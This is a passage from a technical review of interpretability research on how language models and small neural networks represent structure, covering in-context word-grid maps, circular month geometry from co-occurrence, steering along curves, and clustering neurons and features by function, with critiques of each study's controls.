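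Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In the Prefilled condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the Instruction condition, the walk was part of the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after several formatting tokens. Models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first condition and struggled to in the second. Yet the map was about equally good in both. If anything, the energy and the correlation between vector distances and grid distances were slightly better in the Instruction condition. Longer prompts did not help.

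If Arditi's explanation is right, this failure is expected, because an induction head retrieves what followed the current token earlier in the prompt, and in the Instruction condition the current token is no longer the last word of the walk.

The second experiment tested whether models could use a relation that the walk never showed directly. The prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and then a new word to apply the rule to. Accuracy was about 40% on the 4×4 grid and generally poor elsewhere. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of the walk, so they could learn the rule. The models' representations of the words also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the learned structure is "largely inert". Reasoning models from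 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids.

Lepori and colleagues inferred from wrong answers that the map was inert, but they did not test this by intervening on the vectors. Their results also don't show whether the map helps when a model simply continues the walk.

More recent work suggests that a model can start to use such a map without representing it any more accurately. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), including Park, put complete worked demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, a different arrangement of words, and solved examples of moving two steps to the right, so the model could not copy the answer from a demonstration. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tried, including three sizes of Qwen3, as they added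 up to 32 demonstrations.

The energy of the words in the final walk hardly changed, and neither did the accuracy of probes that identify which words were neighbours. But the map formed by the vectors shifted in a direction almost perpendicular to the subspace that encodes the graph, and probes trained on vectors from prompts with demonstrations failed on vectors from prompts without them.

Matsutani and colleagues then erased the graph subspace in the three Qwen3 models, retraining the probe and erasing again 20 times in case the information survived elsewhere. As a control, they made changes of the same size in a perpendicular subspace with the same number of dimensions. Erasing the graph subspace reduced the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations than without. They describe the model's use of the map as partial and note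 that some of the gain in accuracy comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates. Their control is better than Ransome's because it matches the size of the change, but it doesn't rule out that the graph subspace contains other useful information.

The unchanged energy is a problem for inferring meaning from geometry, because two prompts can give the same words nearly the same relative positions even though the model relies on those positions more for one prompt than for the other.

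### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the map plays a role alongside copying. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between walks on a 4×4 grid and walks on a ring, in stretches of 100 words. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal amounts of grid and ring walks, PCA showed both layouts in perpendicular subspaces. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a circuit counting local transitions would blur the two graphs into one.

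Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so perpendicular subspaces are not very surprising. Mixing the two graphs, by averaging over both sets of neighbours, could also preserve both layouts. If a word's place on the ring is unrelated to its place on the grid, a pattern that is smooth on one graph looks almost random on the other. The smoothest patterns of either graph would then have an eigenvalue of about 0.4 under this averaging, compared with about 0 for a typical pattern. Both layouts could therefore be among the leading components even if the model doesn't keep them apart.

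The causal evidence starts with activation patching. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended in the same word. They measured how much higher the model scored that word's grid neighbours than its ring neighbours, then replaced the last position's vector in the ring run with the one from the grid run. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the score difference matches that of the grid run, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

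This shows that the vector controls the answer, but it does not separate the effect of a grid representation from that of whatever else the vector contains. By layer 30 the model has almost finished computing its prediction, so the vector at the last position has to contain that prediction. Replacing the whole vector would therefore transfer the answer whether the model copied it or read it from a map.

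Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by looking separately at edges that had not appeared in the ring prompt. At layer 30, the patch favoured these edges too. But the vector came from the grid prompt, a 1,400-word walk that would have shown almost every edge many times, so an induction circuit in that run could have recalled them.

Their steering experiment used less information. They averaged the last position's vectors over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts and took the difference between the two averages. Adding five times this difference to new ring prompts recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the two graphs, averaged over layers 20 to 28. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector made from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. Subtracting the difference moved predictions in the opposite direction.

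These controls show that the direction carries information about which graph produced the prompt. But it is the same direction for every word, so it can't represent each word's position. It might work partly by favouring certain words. Inner words on the grid have more neighbours than corner words, and a walk visits them twice as often, while on a ring both numbers are the same for every word. The direction had much less effect on the edges missing from the ring prompt, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues take as a sign that local transitions remain important.

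They predicted that a normalised version of the Dirichlet energy, their measure of the geometry, would fall as the model learned the graph. On the ring, it rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with a long one. The reported uncertainty of 0.076 is larger than the rise, so the energy may not have changed, but either way the result does not support the prediction. Vectors unrelated to the ring would score about 1.07 on average, and a perfect circle would score 0.08. The ring in the PCA plot must therefore account for only a small part of the differences between the words' vectors.

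Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, better test whether copying pairs is enough. Each place on their 4×4 grid had four words, and the walk showed one of them at random. They left certain pairs of words from adjacent places out of the prompt but included other pairs from the same two places. Gemma-2-27B still scored the missing continuations above words from places that weren't adjacent, though less clearly than continuations that appeared in the prompt.

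So the model was not simply repeating pairs, but it may not have needed a map either. The four words at each place came from one category, such as animals or foods, so a circuit that matches words by meaning could predict an animal after a food if a different animal had followed a different food earlier in the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors, so their result does not show whether the map was involved.

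### An experiment that could decide between byproduct and mechanism

The existing edits change both a word's place on the map and its identity. A better experiment would separate the two and ask a question that the model cannot answer by copying pairs, such as which word is two steps to the right. The prompt would include Matsutani and colleagues' demonstrations so that the model has a reasonable chance of using the map.

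The experimenter would compute the average change in the vectors from one column of the grid to the next and add it to the vector for the word in the question. If the model uses the map to locate the word, its answer should move one column to the right. Under the byproduct account, the edit might cause wrong answers, but they should not be shifted by one column more often than after a control edit. The control would have to be the same size and obscure the word's identity equally, without moving the word along the grid. The edit should also keep the vector within the range the model normally produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that predictions shift smoothly when edits follow the curved surface on which the vectors lie, but can jump when edits follow a straight line.

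A second test would again use next-word prediction. The experimenter could fill Hosseini and colleagues' hidden grid with unrelated words, so that matching by meaning no longer helps, and again leave out some pairs. If the model still predicted the missing pairs, the experimenter would remove the grid directions while leaving the induction heads intact. If the model uses the map to predict the missing pairs, it should then fail on them but still predict most of the pairs already in the prompt. If it still predicted both kinds of pairs, the grid directions would be a byproduct in this task.

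A result for Llama might not hold for models that duplicate layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found that removing induction heads harmed learning from examples more in both of these kinds of model than in ordinary transformers.

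## Months and other ordered words: geometry from word co-occurrence

A language model forms its map of a word grid from a single prompt, but it learns other maps during training. The vectors for the twelve months, for example, form a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace this circle to how often the months appear near one another in text.

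Their theory starts with simple word vectors like those from skip-gram. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) their overall frequencies. Skip-gram approximately factorises a table with the entries

M(i, j) = 2 · (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

which are close to the pointwise mutual information. A word's coordinates are its values in the table's leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. In effect, this is a spectral node embedding of a graph whose nodes are words.

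### A twelve-month example

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them. It is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each additional month of separation, reaching 1/64 for months half a year apart. Suppose also that each month has the value cos(30° · m), where m is the number of months since January. January then gets 1, April 0, July −1 and October 0.

Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve. The two months at a gap of g, one earlier and one later, have the same weight, and their values add up to

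cos(30°(m − g)) + cos(30°(m + g)) = 2 cos(30°g) · cos(30°m).

This is the month's own value times a number that depends only on the gap. The whole sum is therefore also a multiple of the month's own value, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.98. The matching sine pattern has the same eigenvalue, and plotting the months with the two patterns as coordinates gives a circle.

Patterns that repeat several times a year are also eigenvectors, but they have smaller eigenvalues:

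| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 4% |

The usual PCA plot shows only the first row of the table. On that circle, January and July are exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1. A plot of the second row would put them in the same place. Across all the dimensions in the table, their cosine is −0.31.

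### How well the prediction holds

Karkada and colleagues used English Wikipedia to compute vectors for the 25,000 most common words, and compared them with vectors from the language model Gemma 2 2B. The months formed a circle in both. The years from 1700 to 2020, which don't repeat in a cycle, formed an open curve with ripples, as the theory predicts when co-occurrence falls exponentially with the gap between two years.

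The comparison is mostly by eye. The theory correctly predicts the shapes and relative sizes of the patterns in the word vectors, but usually not their absolute size. Some of the mismatches have obvious causes. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, although Gemma can use context to distinguish the verb from the month. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve. In Gemma, 1735 resembles 1835 and 1935 because the model processes a year digit by digit.

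Separate word and context vectors leave the geometry undetermined, so Karkada and colleagues either give each word one vector or choose starting values that keep the two sets of vectors aligned.

The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as expected by chance, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still put the months in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". A table with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but a table with the months and the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" was not. Two months can therefore be close entirely because of second-order proximity.

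### Taxonomies

Categories can produce geometry in the same way. WordNet, a database of English words, links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that the average entry of M falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words. For a taxonomy of organisms, the fitted average is 1.967 · e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links, so each extra link cuts the average by about 71%.

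Suppose "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted values, the leading eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The next, with an eigenvalue of 2.7, has opposite signs for the plant words and the animal words. Two more, each with an eigenvalue of 1.8, separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish". The broad divisions come first because more pairs of words contribute to them. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for any evenly branching binary tree in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

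They tested the prediction on 15-word trees from many parts of WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each top-level word. Their score compares the space spanned by the first few predicted eigenvectors with the space spanned by the observed ones, and equals 1 if the two coincide. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors scored well above shuffled versions of the same words. The match was not perfect, and they left out words with several meanings.

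Kiho Park and others had earlier explained tree-like geometry by its usefulness. In their theory, the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", so that steering from "bird" to "fish" would not make the output any less about animals. Nava and Wyart found nearly perpendicular differences in Gemma, but also in vectors they had built from the exponential formula alone. They concluded that the organisation may be useful for function but "is not driven by it".

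### A record of the corpus

A sceptic would say that all these shapes reflect the text and would appear whether or not a computation used them. The Wikipedia word vectors are good evidence for this view, because they come straight from a table of counts, with no later layer to use them, and still contain the circle.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves more generally that if a model predicts tokens accurately and certain regularity conditions hold, the distance between two tokens' output vectors reflects how different their contexts are. The guarantee is weaker for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between vector distance and context difference was 0.79.

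The model uses its output vectors to score possible next tokens, and tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. But that doesn't show that the model uses the circular arrangement of month vectors to count months.

### Do models calculate with the circle?

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder features by cosine similarity and found groups that formed circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then had Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do arithmetic with days and months. After intervening on the circles, they concluded that the circles were the basic unit of computation in these tasks.

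*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model could also find the answer by moving halfway round the circle of months, but Llama-3.1-8B does not use this method.

They found where the model does the addition by patching small subspaces of the residual stream at the last token. Up to layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately. After that layer's transformation block, they could no longer change the two separately in a clean way, but they could change the answer. The answers did not reliably form a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

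Patching between tasks gave clearer results. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal answer to "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the internal answer from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14. Across all patches from months to addition, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers.

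The addition still uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which fit decimal numbers rather than the 12 months. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that write to these circles. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

The two studies used different models, so both could be right. But editing the month circle is also a weak test of how the model calculates. If an edit changes August to September at the input, the answer should move by a month whether the model then rotates or adds. Such an edit shows that the model uses the circle to identify the month, which is a simpler causal role than calculating with it.

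### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues instead asked whether the shape of a model's vectors matches the shape of its behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the layer-28 vectors, reduced to 64 dimensions by PCA. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages in their natural order.

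They fitted a second curve to the outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each answer and one for everything else. To compare two outputs, they took the square root of every probability, then divided the straight-line distance between the resulting lists by √2. This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the model's vector with each of 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along a straight line. The last two columns of the table show the outputs' average distance from the output curve. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

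| Task | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Steering in a straight line often made it jump between answers that weren't adjacent.

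Wurgaft and colleagues got similar results for word graphs described in the prompt, where they fitted a surface instead of a curve. On a 5×5 grid, the correlation was 0.99 along the surface and 0.90 in a straight line. On a 9×9 cylinder, it was 0.99 and 0.81. Steering along one direction of the grid hardly changed the predicted position along the other. Like the earlier patching near the end of the network, this does not settle whether the in-context grid is a mechanism or a byproduct.

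Distances along a curve predicted differences in behaviour better than straight-line distances did, and the gap for ages was very large. But the researchers supplied the order of the answers when they fitted both curves, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose the 26 letters had perpendicular vectors of equal length, so that every pair was equally far apart. A curve through them in alphabetical order would still be about five times as long from A to F as from A to B, and so would a similar curve through the outputs.

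The output distance is also measured along the fitted curve, which makes the model's behaviour look more gradual than it is. Suppose the model gives the right day a probability of 0.9 and each neighbouring day 0.05. The direct Hellinger distance between two answers is then 0.76 if they are one day apart, 0.97 if two and 1 if three. Replacing one day's vector with its neighbour's would therefore change the output almost as much as replacing it with a distant day's.

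The smooth steering has a similar explanation. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, and inserting those vectors should produce the answers Tuesday and Wednesday wherever the vectors lie. A useful control would fit both curves with the answers in a shuffled order. If the correlations stayed high, they would not depend on the natural geometry.

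Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a better test by working backwards. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for internal vectors that would produce it. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the resulting path, compared with 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found no evidence that a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday circle means something, such as Monday night or uncertainty between the two days, as it should if the circle is continuous. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. It changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to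 that layer being closer to the output.

Engels and colleagues found that words such as "early" and "late" move a day's vector towards the previous or the next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but found equally large ones for phrases like "very rainy". When they moved the day's vector up to halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction from "early" to "late" that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

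Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps between days either. As prompts became more evenly balanced between two days, the vectors mostly moved towards the centre of the circle while staying in line with one of the two days. After Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days, the vectors from ordinary web text formed seven clusters. They concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. The low sensitivity near each day is weaker evidence for this, because the low sensitivity comes partly from the scores for the weekday names themselves.

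Weekdays are discrete, so continuous quantities may behave differently. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. The researchers call this prediction a belief about the mean and the spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the model's internal vectors traced a smooth curve.

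Here the points between the ends are meaningful, since a mean of 500 is as ordinary as one of 300. Probes could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe trained on two nearby means worked less well on means further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues then steered the last layer's vectors from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predictions had about the right mean but were spread too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

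The scores that produce a bell curve can follow a straight path as its mean rises. The score for a number x only has to equal −(x − μ)²/2σ², plus a constant that is the same for every x, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Expanding the square gives one term without μ, one proportional to μ, and one that is the same for every x and so doesn't affect the probabilities. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 therefore gives a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the same spread. The extra spread in Llama must come from its imperfect approximation of the bell curve or from the rescaling it applies before computing the scores.

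## Clusters of neurons and features: do members share a function?

Researchers can check a model's vectors for the months against the months' known order. Most neurons and features have no such reference, so researchers often sort them into clusters instead, hoping that the members of a cluster share a function. But neurons can be grouped by strong connections to the same neighbours, by the inputs that activate them, or by their effect on the output, and these groupings may not match.

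### Embedding the network itself

A neural network is already a graph, so it can have a node embedding of its own. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made each neuron a node. They joined neurons in adjacent layers by edges, using the absolute value of each connection's weight. Then they divided the graph by spectral clustering:

1. Make a spectral embedding from the first k eigenvectors of the normalised graph Laplacian, where k is the desired number of clusters.
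2. Group the resulting points with k-means, which places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

In the six-node graph, the smoothest non-constant eigenvector has opposite signs in the two triangles, so with k = 2 the second step separates the triangles.

This procedure approximately minimises the normalised cut, or n-cut. Each cluster has a ratio, the total weight of the edges leaving it divided by the sum of its members' degrees, and the n-cut is the sum of these ratios. Each triangle has one edge leaving it and degrees that sum to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7. If we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by k, the number of clusters. For the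 triangles, this is 1/7, or about 14%.

In networks that classify handwritten digits, the chance is much higher. Filan and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from 20 trained networks and divided each network into ten clusters. On average, an edge led out of its cluster 71% of the time, or 67% if training had used dropout. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, the figure was 74%. Each of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled versions, so chance does not explain the clusters. However, about two-thirds of the connection weight crosses their boundaries.

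Two neurons in the same layer have no edge between them in this graph, so they end up in the same cluster because they connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after (second-order proximity). Because the graph uses absolute values, a neuron that raises the score for "7" has the same edge as one that lowers it by the same amount.

### Lesions and made-to-order images

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested what such clusters do in image classifiers of various sizes. The researchers also tried a second kind of graph, whose edge weights are the squared correlations between pairs of neurons' activations. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

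One test was a lesion, which cuts all of a group's connections. A group is important if this lowers the network's accuracy a lot. Hod and colleagues also checked whether the damage was uneven across classes of image, by subtracting the smallest drop in accuracy for any class from the largest. In the other test, feature visualisation, they optimised an image to activate a group as strongly as possible and recorded the total activation. If a single image can excite the whole group, its members probably respond to related things, which they call coherence.

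The table gives results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means a typical cluster scored the same as random groups.

| Network and images | Drop in accuracy | Unevenness across classes | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
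| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | — |

In three of the five networks, a typical cluster was less important than a random group. In all five, though, the clustering found more groups of high importance than chance would. Hod and colleagues ranked each cluster against its random groups and averaged the negative logarithms of the ranks, a measure that rises when many clusters are near the top. Chance would give 0.98, and the networks scored from 1.29 to 2.54. The clusters did not specialise in particular classes, since lesions to them damaged the classes more evenly than lesions to random groups did.

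The visualisation scores for these clusters are close to 1. Clusters based on activations scored as high as 1.38 in the CIFAR-10 network, but the test is partly circular for them, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together are likely to be excited by the same image.

The lesions showed that some clusters matter to the network, which the n-cut alone could not have shown. They did not show that a cluster's members share a function, because each lesion removed the whole cluster at once. A cluster of twenty neurons with twenty different indispensable functions would pass the same test. A better test would lesion the members one at a time and compare which images the network then gets wrong.

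The clearest sign of a division of labour came from a task with two parts, in which the network saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all the clusters in its first layer responded mainly to one half of the image or the other. This alone doesn't show what the neurons do with that input.

### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Suppose two neurons in a digit classifier both respond to a vertical stroke, but one raises the score for "1" and the other lowers the score for "0". They are similar upstream, in what activates them, but different downstream, in what they affect. Two other neurons might be similar only downstream, if one responds to sevens with a crossbar and the other to sevens without one, but both raise the score for "7".

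Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two kinds of similarity in 249 small networks trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One upstream measure was the covariance of two neurons' activations across images. The other compared how sensitive the neurons were to each pixel. Their simplest downstream measure for neurons i and j was

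S(i, j) = | average over images of Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂hᵢ) · (∂yₖ/∂hⱼ) |,

where ∂yₖ/∂hᵢ is the rate at which output k changes as neuron i becomes more active. The measure is large if small changes to the two neurons move the same outputs. The remaining measure used second derivatives of the training error, which show how far the effect of changing one neuron depends on the other. Lange and colleagues also tried a normalised version of each measure, then clustered every layer by all eight.

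The measures were expected to agree broadly, but clusters from upstream measures showed little agreement with clusters from downstream measures. Within each of these two families, clusters from different measures usually agreed. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, which is unsurprising because an untrained neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are random and unrelated. Surprisingly, training reduced the split only slightly.

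These networks are small and their task is easy. The downstream measures are derivatives, which predict the effects of tiny changes, so a full lesion could give different results. Still, the result is a problem for any similarity computed from activations alone. Correlation and co-activation are both upstream measures, and neither uses the weights that connect the neurons to later layers. In these networks, grouping neurons by activation would have produced mostly the wrong groups for predicting their effects.

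Dropout made the clusters much more distinct, especially by the upstream measures. Lange and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a network benefits from near-copies of its neurons when training switches neurons off at random. They suggest that the same effect may explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in the earlier study. A network can therefore score as highly modular because it contains many duplic ​ates, without having divided its task into parts.

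### Lobes of features that are active together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features that are active together also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran the model on 50,000 documents in blocks of 256 tokens. Two features counted as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block, even if they were never active on the same token.

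The measure of co-occurrence that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Let a be the number of blocks in which both features are active, b and c the numbers in which only one or only the other is, and d the number in which neither is. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks. If they were independent, they would share about 4 blocks, and φ would be 0. If they share 15, then a = 15, b = c = 5 and d = 75, which gives φ = 0.69.

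Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the table of phi coefficients and called the clusters lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The clustering did not use the features' directions, so the researchers could test whether the lobes occupied different regions of the space of decoder directions.

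In one test, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions, then calculated the adjusted mutual information between these geometric clusters and the lobes. This measures how much knowing a feature's lobe helps to predict its geometric cluster, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusterings. The result was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the geometric labels. In the other test, they trained a logistic regression to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on unseen features was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

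Co-activation and direction are clearly related, but these numbers don't measure how strongly. With 16,000 features, even a modest relation would be many standard deviations from chance. Random directions are also a weak control. In a similar SAE, Li and colleagues found that a feature's position among the principal components depends partly on how often it is active, and frequency also affects co-occurrence. A stricter control would shuffle directions only among features with similar frequencies.

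Li and colleagues call the lobes functional, by analogy with brain regions, but here "functional" means only that the features in a lobe tend to be active in the same documents. The researchers did not remove or amplify any feature. A feature for opening brackets and one for Python comments may both belong to the code lobe while promoting different tokens.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did intervene on groups of co-active features, though on much smaller ones. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples followed by a prompt such as "The capital city of China is". They built a graph by linking two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding features active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, they treated each connected piece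 of the graph as a component.

Deng and colleagues set components to zero and found that usually only two or three per prompt had much effect on the prediction. They used these effects to help choose a component, or sometimes a combination, for each concept and each relation. They then removed the chosen features for China, amplified those for Nigeria, and asked the model about China. The swap counted as successful if the model answered for Nigeria.

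| Task | Swap the concept | Swap the relation | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, this is strong evidence that the whole component carries the concept. Using the component worked better than using the single most influential feature, which swapped the country 83% of the time. Removing country components left accuracy on the verb task at 100%. But removing verb components reduced accuracy on questions about countries to 73%, so the features that were active together while the model transformed a verb were not specific to that task.

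Co-activation produced the candidates, but ablation was needed to find the few that mattered. Even in the successful cases, members of a component may represent the same signal rather than have separate but similar functions. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so a separate SAE at each layer may be picking up the same signal in some of the China component's features.

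### Separate functions in shared neurons

If removing a group of neurons impairs one task but not another, the first task may just be more fragile. To rule out fragility as the only explanation, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations in small recurrent networks of 256 neurons. In one experiment, the network received noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, along with a signal indicating which of the two to report. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour and the signal. Saha and colleagues trained an invertible matrix Q to rewrite the network's internal vector h as Qh, so that one block of coordinates was enough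 to report motion and another to report colour. To remove a function, they set its block to zero at every time step, applied Q⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and let the network continue.

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| All other coordinates | 72% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing the motion block almost eliminated the network's ability to judge motion but hardly affected its ability to judge colour. Removing the colour block showed the reverse pattern nearly as clearly. The other coordinates evidently support both tasks.

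Saha and colleagues score a dissociation by subtracting the larger of the two unintended drops in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones, counting negative results as 0. The score here was about 0.28. It stayed near 0 when they could only sort neurons into groups or only rotate the coordinates. The two functions were separable, though their directions were not perpendicular.

High cosine similarity does not rule out separate functions. Suppose that, in the linear network, motion evidence of strength m adds m · (1, 0) to the hidden state, and colour evidence of strength c adds c · (0.9, 0.436). The two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, so a method based on cosine similarity would probably group them together. Standard ablation of the colour direction would also shrink the motion vector from length 1 to 0.44. But the second coordinate depends only on colour, so a different ablation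 can compute c from it, subtract exactly c · (0.9, 0.436), and leave motion intact.

Perpendicular directions can be just as misleading. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. The directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation, and the cosine between them was −0.03, so they looked like two separate modules. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network must have relied on information in other directions.

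Random matrices that stretched space by the same amounts as Q scored only 0.001, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. These low scores suggest that a matrix can't split just any network into two functions by being flexible.

Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 tasks at once and tried to separate two of them: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks whose neurons use tanh, which squashes activations to between −1 and 1, removing groups of neurons gave a score of 0.00. Allowing rotations raised the score to 0.37, and allowing any invertible matrix raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, removing groups of neurons alone gave 0.59. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, no linear map scored much above 0.05 in either kind of network.

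Clustering the tanh neurons would therefore have missed a real division of labour. But the method that found it needs the answers to both tasks to train Q, so researchers can use it to test a division they already have in mind, while clustering can suggest one they have not thought of.

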